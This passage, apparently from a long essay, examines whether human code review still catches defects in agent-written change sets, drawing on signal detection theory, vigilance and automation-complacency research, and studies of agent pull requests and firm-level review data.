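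In signal detection theory, an observer can miss a target because of low sensitivity or a high threshold. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell targets from everything else, and the threshold is how much evidence the observer requires before raising an alarm. Suppose reading a change set leaves a reviewer with some level of suspicion. For sound change sets, this level has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For defective ones, it has the same standard deviation but a higher mean, *d′*, which measures sensitivity. The reviewer rejects every change set whose level of suspicion exceeds the threshold.

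The reviewer in the earlier example refuses 60% of defective change sets and 5% of sound ones. If suspicion follows a normal distribution, these rates imply a threshold of 1.64 and a *d′* of 1.90. The table keeps *d′* at 1.90 and varies only the threshold.

| Threshold | Sound change sets refused | Defective change sets refused | Refusals that are right if 10% are defective | Refusals that are right if 1% are defective |
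|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 20% | 85% | 32% | 4% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 60% | 57% | 11% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 33% | 79% | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 12% | 93% | 54% |

The reviewer understands the code equally well in every row. The detection rate falls from 60% in the second row to 12% in the last only because the reviewer wants more evidence before objecting.

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that this demand rose considerably when targets were rare, while observers' ability to distinguish targets from other items did not change reliably. The shift was no smaller for radiologists and airport screeners than for novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts,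 so the average may be somewhat too high.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people sorting images sometimes lower their threshold as targets become rare and start counting doubtful cases as targets. In code review, an author will usually answer a mistaken objection within a day, but a missed defect may come to light months later, to someone other than the reviewer, or never. This imbalance should make reviewers object less, although these experiments didn't test uneven feedback.

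Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, for how long a person searches before deciding that nothing is there. This threshold may matter more in a long change set. A reviewer who stops after 100 lines of a 4,000-line change will miss any defects in the other 3,900, even if they readily object to problems in the lines they read.

### What follows if agents improve

Suppose better agents reduce the defective share of change sets from 10% to 1%. A reviewer who keeps the old threshold will now be wrong in nearly nine out of ten refusals, as calculated earlier. If the reviewer instead adjusts the threshold so that more than half of refusals are still right, the table shows that the detection rate falls from 60% to 12%.

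The team still lets fewer defective change sets through, about 9 in every 1,000 compared with 40 before. But all of that improvement comes from the better agents, and review now stops only about one in nine defective change sets. If the agents also submit ten times as many change sets, about 88 defective ones get through, more than twice as many as before the agents improved. With the old threshold, the number would have stayed at 40.

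It would be wrong to call this shift a bias without knowing the costs. Let *p* be the share of change sets that are defective, *F* the cost of refusing a sound one and *M* the cost of approving a defective one. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

*d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) · ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) · (*F*/*M*)].

The best threshold rises as *p* falls, so even a reviewer who weighs everything correctly should object less when defects are rare. If a threshold of 1.64 was right when 10% of change sets were defective, a missed defect must do about 2.4 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. With the same ratio of harms and 1% defective, the best threshold is 2.91 and the detection rate is 16%. Most of the fall in detection is therefore what a sensible reviewer would produce. Raising the threshold this way becomes a mistake when the remaining defects are unusually harmful, because a higher *M*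 calls for a lower threshold. For example, a reviewer who is as lenient with payment code as with help pages has set the threshold for payment code too high.

The rarity of each kind of defect may matter as well as the overall defect rate. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to see. If reviewers behave similarly, someone who finds a missing error message every week could still overlook the one change in a year that lets strangers read customer records.

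The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Detection of rare targets improved only when they inserted short periods in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) pursues a related idea, adding known targets to the search. Planting defects could therefore improve software reviewers' detection as well as measure it, because defects would be less rare. But the periods with common targets also increased false alarms, as expected if they lowered the threshold for reporting a target without changing sensitivity.

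### Trust in work that usually passes

A reviewer may also look less closely because the agent is usually right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions for automation complacency: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and misses failures as a result. It is reasonable to check a reliable system less than an unreliable one, so checking less is complacency only when the person checks less than they should. In terms of the formula, a complacent reviewer acts as if *p* were lower than it is.

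Automation bias is the related tendency to accept what a system reports and stop looking for other evidence. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) account, in which complacency and automation bias both amount to insufficient monitoring and involve a lack of attention. Both tend to get worse under a high workload, and both affect experts as well as beginners. Complacency is more common with highly reliable systems, but *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* mentions an experiment in which people caught fewer errors with a quite unreliable system than when working manually.

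Passing tests could contribute to automation bias in code review. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises a clinician that a case is normal. The green mark on a pull request that has passed its tests is a similar message. Code that passes is more likely to be sound than code that fails, but an agent that runs the tests before it submits will nearly always produce a green mark, so the mark does little to help the reviewer tell its change sets apart.

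If the agent also wrote the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect both the code and the tests. For example, an agent told that a discount code is valid until March 31 may misread this as excluding the last day, then write a test confirming that the shop rejects the code on March 31. The test passes, but a customer who uses the code that day doesn't get the discount.

Tidy code can mislead in a similar way. When a person wrote the code, careless names and leftover fragments often suggested that the author had hurried, and a reviewer could slow down there. An agent can write consistent names and neat comments around faulty logic, so experienced reviewers may be less able to tell where to look. This reasoning is by analogy from pilots and clinicians. It explains how reviewers of agents' work could become complacent, but determining whether they do requires data on reviewers.

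### Attention over a long session

Even a reviewer who distrusts the agent may get tired. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare and unpredictable signals. People get worse at detecting these signals the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and they cannot sustain efficient attention for hours. Unlike complacency, in which an observer sees little need to look for the signal, the vigilance decrement can affect someone who is trying to find it.

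Results from vigilance experiments may not apply directly to someone six hours into a 4,000-line diff. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. Code also stays in view, so a reviewer who notices a lapse in attention can reread the lines, while someone watching a display can miss the signal in a lapse of a few seconds. Reviewers can also take a break whenever they like.

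In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. This competes to some extent with the explanation that reviewers miss defects because their threshold for objecting is too high. If a reviewer's mind is elsewhere, a lower threshold won't help with lines they scrolled past without taking in.

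The experiment by Baum and colleagues offers a little evidence from code review itself. Participants spent an average of 30 minutes on the first large change set and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. That is about 7 defects an hour in the first and nearly 9 in the second, so they seem to have stopped sooner without getting worse at reading. They found the swap mentioned above about equally often in either position (9 of 25 times when it was in the first large change set and 10 of 25 in the second). But the experiment took a median of 84 minutes, so it can't show what happens in a third or fourth hour.

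### Who pays for a missed defect

Incentives can also lead reviewers to stop sooner. Careful reading immediately takes time away from their own work, and refusing a change annoys a colleague that day. A missed defect does its harm later, and it harms other people, such as customers and the engineer on call, more than the reviewer.

Suppose again that 10% of change sets are defective and that 1.64 is the best threshold for the company. If the reviewer bears the full loss from a mistaken refusal but only a tenth of the loss from a missed defect, the formula for the best threshold gives 2.86 for the reviewer. At that threshold, the detection rate falls from 60% to 17%, even though the reviewer's skill and attention haven't changed.

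A similar calculation applies to whether to read a change set at all. The 4,000-line change set needs 13.3 hours of careful reading. If it has a 10% chance of containing one serious defect, and a careful reader has a 50% chance of finding it, the team needs about 267 hours of reading for each defect found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the defect would do. It clearly is for a serious leak of customer data, but not for a misaligned button. The reading may rarely be worthwhile for the reviewer personally.

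The evidence on incentives is indirect. Baum and colleagues saw signs that the 15 participants who worked in a quiet room at their company were more motivated than those who took part online. The company group's reviewing time fell less between the two large change sets. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards weakened the low-prevalence effect, especially when some targets earned more than others. But when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity affected performance more. If that holds for code review, praise or bonuses for finding serious defects would help but not fully make up for the rarity of those defects.

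Adding reviewers can weaken each one's incentive to read carefully. The earlier figure of 64% for two reviewers, each with a 40% chance of finding the defect, assumes that neither reads less carefully because of the other. If relying on each other halves their individual chances to 20%, together they find the defect 36% of the time, less often than the 40% for a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will look. In the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, working in pairs did not improve the detection of rare targets, and at Lucent, teams of four found no more defects than teams of two. People relying on each other could explain either result, but neither result shows that they did.

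### Unable to find the defect or not looking for it

Suppose two reviewers approve the same long change set, which has a bug in the rules for who can open customer records. One read the faulty line and saw nothing wrong with it, while the other never opened the file. Their approvals look identical in the project's history, and both reviewers might say afterwards that the change set was too long.

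The first reviewer has a sensitivity problem, so telling them to be more careful will achieve little. They may need to know more about the access rules or to see the related files side by side, or someone else should do the review. The second may be able to find the fault but need time, a reason to look or a pointer to the right file, so more training would not help them. Limits of working memory contribute mainly to the first problem, and incentives and complacency to the second. Either problem could cause the position effect, because a reviewer may be exhausted by the last file or may just give it less time.

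A team that plants defects can find out with fairly little effort whether a reviewer missed one through inattention or because they couldn't recognize it. Someone can show the reviewer only the relevant file and any others needed to understand it, then ask whether anything in the relevant file is wrong. A reviewer who now finds the defect could have found it before, but one who still misses it probably couldn't have, however much time they had. The question makes people more suspicious, so the team should include some files with no defects and count the false alarms.

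Reviewers are sometimes right to skip files, such as generated ones, and for low-risk code the 267 hours may be better spent elsewhere. But the usual approval doesn't show that they skipped anything. If reviewers recorded which files they skipped and why, their colleagues could at least disagree before the merge.

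## What happens when people review agent-written code

A direct test of complacency would give reviewers real change sets from a coding agent and comparable ones written by people, then count the known defects they find in each. Published experiments that do this are hard to find. *Looks Fine to Me*, in which people missed silent defects, comes close, but its participants were programming with an agent rather than approving a finished change set. Most experiments keep the code the same and change only what reviewers are told about its origin.

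### The same code under different labels

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly labeled the code as written by a junior or principal engineer, with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. But engineers rated the same code lower in quality, readability and security when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work.

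An agent's pull request often names the developer who assigned the work. Reviewers may therefore trust the same agent output more when that developer is a senior colleague, although the experiment didn't test this.

The result for the AI label may not hold everywhere, because almost all participants (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI accounted for nearly all of that difference. The Microsoft label also described a person who had used AI as a tool rather than an agent that did the whole task. The researchers can't tell how many participants noticed the label.

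Butler and colleagues measured opinions and comment counts but did not report how many planted bugs participants found. Commenting was optional at first, and some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one. A team could adopt the same rule to prevent approvals without comments, but a reviewer can satisfy it with a remark about a variable name.

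Labelling code as AI-generated may affect how long reviewers look at it more than what they think of it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled each segment as generated by a fictional AI tool for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 5 seconds on a 6-line segment that otherwise took 15, and by 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line segment. The difference was negligible for very short or simple segments.

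The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, since short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label made no difference to jump length, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't assess whether anyone found them, so it is unknown whether the extra reading time helped, as the inspection studies suggest it generally does.

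*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) is the experiment closest to a real test of approval. Its 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. The revision was correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and the label named a person or an AI as the source. This design can measure the approval rates for defective and sound changes, which are the two rates in the earlier formula. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no clear sign that it mattered more for complex code. However, accepting one suggested revision is a much smaller decision than approving a long change set.

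*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two smaller studies that did find effects of labels. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine, though the machine was a repair tool that predated large language models. In the other, 28 students validated and repaired AI-generated code, and those who knew its origin put in more effort and did better.

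These experiments provide no evidence that an AI label by itself makes reviewers careless. Where the label had an effect, it usually made them slower or stricter. But label experiments keep the code the same, so they can't show whether its appearance affects reviewers. The worry that agents write neat code around faulty logic, and that reviewers check such code less carefully, remains untested.

### What reviewers say they do

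Rahman, Alam and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking them matching questions about human and AI pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted AI pull requests less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts, 44% would block approval of AI work, compared with 19% for human work. For AI pull requests, 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for human ones, and respondents relied less on test coverage.

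These answers describe vigilant reviewers, but they are self-reported. The eye-tracking participants also reported reading more thoroughly, and their eye movements only partly supported this. A reviewer who intends to work through the critical cases may not do so for the tenth pull request of the afternoon. The survey is good evidence that reviewers know they should be careful with agents' work, so if they turn out to be careless, ignorance of the risk is unlikely to be the reason.

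### Maintainers and the same change twice

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported a study in which four active maintainers from three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written fixes as pull requests. The fixes were for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that uses automated tests to decide whether a fix works. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the fixes, and 265 of the fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each fix and, if not, gave their main reason.

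The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which pull requests came from people. They accepted only about 68% of them. A perfectly consistent review process would have accepted them all again, so the different verdicts must come from the reviewing. Some changes may have gone to a maintainer with different tastes, and a project's standards may have risen since the original merge. Working without the projects' usual automated checks might also have made the maintainers more cautious.

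Many of the disagreements were about finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. If they accepted 68%, around half of the changes they refused were nearly ready by their own ratings. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of a serious fault, and a single approval can also be weak evidence that there is none.

METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate that good changes could get and divides the AI results by it. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The grader's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the models' adjusted acceptance rates.

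Dividing by 68% corrects for good changes that the maintainers refused but not for bad ones that they accepted. Let *q* be the share of AI fixes that are really good enough and *r* the chance that a maintainer accepts one that isn't. The acceptance rate is then

0.68·*q* + *r*·(1 − *q*).

Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 gives the share of fixes that are good enough only if maintainers never accept inadequate ones. If they accept 10% of inadequate fixes, an acceptance rate of 34% means that about 41% of the fixes are good enough, not 50%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. With sampling error, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score for a 34% acceptance rate could be between 42% and 62%. METR's stated margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

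Maintainers rejected fixes that had passed the tests for three main reasons: the fixes didn't properly solve the problem, they broke other code in the project, or they were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Over successive Anthropic models, the failures shifted towards the last kind. For example, maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's fixes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were only about code quality.

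The maintainers, who didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each change, objected to what they saw as functional faults that the tests had missed. Attentive reviewers can apparently add something to automated tests, even when a machine wrote the code. However, nobody independently checked that the faults were real, so the study gives no detection rate. The conditions were also favourable. The maintainers knew the projects, received an hourly wage and earned a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and the human-written changes averaged only about 17 lines. The study doesn't show whether the same people would have noticed the same faults in a 4,000-line change set at the end of a working day.

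METR did not intend its study as a fair comparison of humans and models. The models had one attempt, while the human authors could usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents have improved a great deal since, so the acceptance rates are out of date, but human reviewers are probably still inconsistent.

### Duplicated code and mild comments

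*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims that reviewers overlook a particular weakness in agents' code. The study drew on AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests from coding agents. It compared agents with people on how much their new code repeated code already in the project, and on the emotional tone of reviewers' comments.

To measure repetition, they used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that functions that do similar things get similar vectors. They then compared every new function *f* in a pull request with every function *g* that already existed. The pull request's redundancy score is the highest similarity among all these pairs:

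max cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*)),

where **v** is the vector of a function and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. This can detect a function that repeats the logic of an existing one in different words, which a search for identical text would miss. The researchers also used a tool to exclude functions that someone had only moved or renamed. Over 617 pull requests from a single project, crewAI, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

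Agents probably duplicated more code in this project, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison doesn't adjust for the number of new functions in each pull request. The score is a maximum, so a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a high score. If each new function had a 10% chance of closely matching an old one, a pull request with five new functions would have a 41% chance of containing at least one match.

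Huang and colleagues measured the tone of human comments on a wider set of 3,858 pull requests from many Python projects, using a classifier that assigns text to six emotions or to "neutral". Comments on agents' pull requests scored higher for neutrality, joy and sadness than comments on human pull requests, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers conclude that AI code looks plausible, which hides its redundancy from reviewers and may make them less careful.

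The data show only that the comments were milder. The redundancy scores come from one project and the emotion scores from many, and the researchers never linked the two for individual pull requests. To show that duplication misled reviewers, they would have to find that reviewers failed to mention duplicated functions in agents' pull requests, ideally more often than in people's. Milder comments also have simpler explanations. There is little point in being angry at a program, and a reviewer who expects an agent to act on a comment may write it as a plain instruction. The classifier was trained on general English and may misread technical remarks. The scores also exclude reviewers who approved without commenting, whose approvals are of most concern here.

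GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* overstates this finding. It cites the same study to claim that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agents' code, but Huang and colleagues measured neither approvals nor how reviewers felt about giving them. The guide's advice to search the project for an existing equivalent of each new helper function is still sensible, since the search takes little time and its value doesn't depend on how reviewers feel.

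### References to code outside the diff

Reviewers can't detect a duplicated function, for example, from the diff alone, because the older function is elsewhere in the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined how often reviewers use knowledge from outside the diff, based on 92,042 comments that people had left on specific lines of agents' pull requests. A program checked whether each comment named an existing function, file or other item in the project that the pull request didn't touch. In one case, an agent had changed some documentation, and the reviewer pointed out that another existing function was more commonly used.

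About 6.5% of the comments, or some 6,000, named something outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the program only recognises names and would miss a comment like "we already have something for this". Such references were more common in larger projects, with the odds about 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Most of that increase seems to occur between small and medium-sized projects.

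Human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two. So there is no sign here that reviewers stop thinking about the rest of the project when an agent wrote the code. But the study only analyzes comments that reviewers wrote, so it can't count the references they should have made. A project with only one review comment a year would score 100% if that comment was about a function outside the diff.

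Reviewers may more typically leave no comments. Farrag cites a comparison of agent and human pull requests in which the median pull request in both groups had no line comments, and people intervened in a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the humans'.

### One-minute merges and long exchanges

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham et al., 2026) found that 28.3% of a sample of 33,707 agent pull requests from AIDev were merged within a minute. The paper describes two regimes, one in which agents succeed at once on narrow tasks and another in which they struggle through rounds of feedback and sometimes give up.

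The instant merges were somewhat smaller than the rest, with a median of 68 changed lines compared with 104. But reading 68 lines in a minute is a rate of more than 4,000 lines an hour, about four times the speed at which CM Crossroads suspected that reviewers weren't really looking. So reviewers can't have read a typical one of these pull requests carefully between its opening and its merge.

Review could have taken place earlier, and the differences between agents make this plausible. The table shows the instant merges alongside the share of pull requests eventually merged in a sample of Python projects, a figure taken from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026).

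| Agent | Merged within a minute (Dao and colleagues) | Eventually merged, of those closed (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 42.9% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 2.9% | 76% |
| Devin | 1.0% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.1% | 69% |

Codex produced about 98% of instant merges. Without it, the share of instant merges falls from 28.3% to under 2%. Codex users can export a pull request from OpenAI's tool, so they may have already reviewed the code there, making the pull request a formality. Or they may have only glanced at a summary before opening and merging the pull request. GitHub's records are the same in both cases.

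Long, failing exchanges over agents' pull requests do happen and take up reviewers' time, but they aren't the normal alternative to an instant merge. Projects accepted 68.7% of the agents' pull requests that weren't merged instantly. Dao and colleagues call it "ghosting" when a rejected pull request received human feedback and then no further commit for more than 14 days. In their audit of 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, 3.8% were ghosted. Large changes to several parts of a project, submitted without a plan, were the most likely to end this way. An agent usually works when someone tells it to, so in some of these cases the person may have lost interest.

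Comparisons with human pull requests mostly show small differences, and not all in the same direction. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If human pull requests averaged two rounds, that would be about a quarter of a round more. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) found slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge for agents, whereas the many instant merges suggest that agents' work goes through quickly. Since these two results also come from AIDev, the choice of pull requests must account for much of the disagreement.

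Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people. Most differences between the two groups were too small to matter in practice. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's, or less likely, to introduce a later bug, although most of those differences weren't statistically significant.

That is reassuring about the merged code, but it doesn't show that reviewers did their job. In the earlier example, the careful reviewer received work that was 10% defective, and 4.5% of what they approved was defective. If an agent submitted work that was only 4.5% defective, the merged code would be just as good even if nobody read it. Equal quality after the merge could therefore mean equally good review, or better agents and worse review. Telling which requires data on what reviewers rejected and whether they were right.

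### What predicts acceptance and effort

Pansuriya and colleagues trained models to predict whether a project would merge a pull request from information available when it was opened. The lengths of the description and the title ranked above most measures of how much code had changed as predictors. There are two reasons to be cautious about treating this as evidence that reviewers judge pull requests mainly by their presentation.

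First, the models predicted acceptance poorly. About 92% of the pull requests were merged, and the best model was right no more often than one that always predicts a merge. Given one merged and one refused pull request at random, it would rank the merged one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Second, the models counted characters and a few features such as links, and didn't assess what the text meant. Long descriptions may persuade reviewers, but they may also just be customary in projects that merge most of what they receive, or come from authors who do better work.

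The amount of discussion depends more on the code. When the same researchers predicted the number of review comments, the lines added and deleted and the number of files mattered more. Dao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between a pull request's size and the number of reviews and comments it received, while a model that read only the description was hardly better than chance at identifying the pull requests that would need the most. Larger change sets therefore get more of reviewers' attention, but as in the Nuremberg inspections, the increase may be too small for the amount of code. The model by Pansuriya and colleagues explained only 20% of the variation in comments and 12% in time to merge.

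### Why merge time says little about attention

Researchers often measure review attention by the time from opening to merging because GitHub records it for every merged pull request, but most of that time usually isn't spent reading. Suppose one pull request waits 20 hours in a queue before a colleague skims it for two minutes and merges it. Suppose that for another, a developer spends an hour reading the diff in the agent's own tool, then opens the pull request and merges it 40 seconds later. The first took 1,800 times as long to merge but got a thirtieth of the reading time.

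Time spent in a queue can hide differences in how carefully reviewers read. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that pull requests from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review. In the same data, the agent's identity explained only about 1% of the variation in waiting times. Automated checks, time zones and release schedules all add hours in which nobody is reading. If an agent opens its pull request before starting work, the wait also includes the agent's working time.

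The tasks differ as well. According to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, developers mostly use agents for repetitive, well-structured work, which takes less time to check properly. Quickly merging a spelling fix, for example, is no cause for concern. Comparing reviews of agent-written and human-written changes therefore partly means comparing easy tasks with hard ones. Controlling for the number of lines doesn't fix this, because a short change can be difficult.

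In many projects, the developer who started the agent can merge its work without asking anyone. Where a project requires approval, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval of Copilot's work. This may be one reason Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, more than any other agent's. Pull requests from Codex and Devin typically got one or two quick reviews. But the data contained review records for only 51% of Copilot's pull requests and 5% of Codex's, and the averages cover only pull requests with such records.

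A single average for "agents" is nearly meaningless because it depends on which agents are in the sample. Codex wrote about 65% of the pull requests that Dao and colleagues studied. A sample with fewer Codex pull requests would show far fewer instant merges, even if reviewers behaved the same way.

A better measure would record when a reviewer opens each file and how long it stays on screen, as Fregnan and colleagues did in their experiment. It would still overstate attention when someone leaves a file open and walks away, but it would at least distinguish reading time from the time a change spends waiting for review.

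### Public projects and companies

Nearly all of this repository evidence comes from public projects on GitHub, and much of it from one dataset, AIDev. Agreement among studies that use AIDev is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies. The studies also usually exclude projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

Researchers have to recognise agents' work from traces such as branch names, account names or a line crediting Claude as co-author. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues count a pull request as human if it has none of these traces and no bot submitted it. If a developer pastes in an agent's code and removes the credit, the pull request is therefore counted as human. If a fifth of the human group were really agents' work, and that work were typical of agents, the measured differences between agents and people would be a fifth smaller than the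 true ones. This could help explain why so many of the differences are negligible.

Review also works differently in a company than in a public project. Maintainers of a public project may get pull requests from strangers, which they can ignore without consequences, and a project with one active developer has nobody else to review the code. An employee usually reviews the work of a colleague who needs it for a deadline, and can't leave it unanswered for long. Companies are also more likely to require a second person's approval, which would make one-minute merges rarer but wouldn't necessarily make reviewers read more carefully.

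## Whether approvals still filter changes

To find out whether approvals still filter out bad changes, a team needs the two rates in the earlier formula, which are how often reviewers approve defective change sets and how often they approve sound ones. Code platforms don't record these rates, so researchers look for signs of rubber-stamping in the comments, approval times, refusals and reverts that platforms do record, though each of these can mislead.

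### Signs of rubber-stamping

The easiest sign of rubber-stamping to count is an approval without a written comment. Graphite, which sells code review tools, found such approvals on 49% of the merged pull requests in its data. Among pull requests that active developers had merged since January 2023, 8.4% had several reviewers who all approved without a comment.

*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) studies superficial reviews, which the researchers call "LGTM smells" after "looks good to me", a phrase reviewers often write when they approve. The researchers say these reviews can lead to severe bugs, reopened issues and extra work. Because superficial reviews are hard to detect automatically, they sorted reviews from five large projects by whether they had comments and examined the effects of each kind. They hypothesized that reviews without comments are more often superficial.

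That is plausible, but the two groups also contain different kinds of changes. Reviewers have little to say about a spelling correction, so changes approved without comments could cause fewer bugs than others even if nobody read them. Some reviewers also discuss a change in person and then approve it without commenting. A long comment no longer shows that a person examined the code, because an agent can draft it.

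Another sign is the implied reading speed, which is the number of changed lines divided by the time between submission and approval. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, found that Codex pull requests got through review about ten times faster than people's, and therefore doubted that the reviews were thorough. But this measure can only raise suspicion, because the interval includes time spent waiting in a queue and leaves out any reading before submission.

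As described earlier, the refusal rate makes a reviewer who refuses change sets at random look strict. It also depends on the quality of the work, so it falls when agents improve, even if reviewers are just as careful.

Reverts are closer to the harm that review should prevent, but they miss faults that nobody notices or that a team repairs with a new change. Reverts also depend on which agent wrote the code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, the odds of a revert were half the human baseline for the best agent and 1.31 times the baseline for the worst. Switching between these two agents could change a project's revert odds by a factor of about 2.6 even if its reviewers behaved exactly as before. The differences between agents may partly reflect the tasks that people give them.

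Only planted defects measure detection directly, but the measured rate will be too high if they are cruder than real defects or if reviewers read more carefully because they know about the test. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted defects, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer finds 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%.

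### What happened at companies that adopted agents

No published study has planted defects across many companies to test reviewers, so the main evidence against a general collapse of review comes from work records. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps firms analyse their engineering teams' activity. The data combine coding activity, calendars and task trackers, and record when each firm adopted AI tools.

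A simple comparison before and after adoption would mislead, because review times may have been rising anyway. Chen and Stratton therefore used a design called staggered difference-in-differences. In an invented example, firm A adopts agents in March, and its average review time rises from 20 hours to 33. Firm B has not yet adopted them, and its average rises from 20 hours to 23 over the same months. The estimated effect is

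(A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = 13 − 3 = 10 hours.

In this staggered design, firms adopt agents at different times, so each firm can serve as a comparison for earlier adopters until it adopts agents itself. The analysis combines many such comparisons. It does not require firms to start with equal review times, but it assumes that without agents, their review times would have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton argue that this is reasonable because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail if, for example, firms tended to adopt agents just as their reviewers were becoming overloaded for other reasons.

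The paper changed considerably between versions. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026, and Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) gives its main results on review. The November version extends to August 2026 and covers 655 firms and 720,542 developers, figures that Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) also gives. The programmer Woodruff describes that version's findings in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The table lists the two versions separately.

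| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49%, submission to merge | +56.1%, submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The differences are large enough to matter, since the August estimates ruled out an increase in completed tasks of more than 12% and the November estimate is 13.7%. But in both versions, firms produced much more code, finished at most slightly more work, and took longer to review each pull request. If reviewers had generally approved the extra code unread, reviews should have become shorter and comments rarer.

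Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version. Woodruff now says that review still works under heavy load, with reviewers catching bad changes and sending them back. In Woodruff's view, these rejections explain why so much extra code leads to so little extra finished work.

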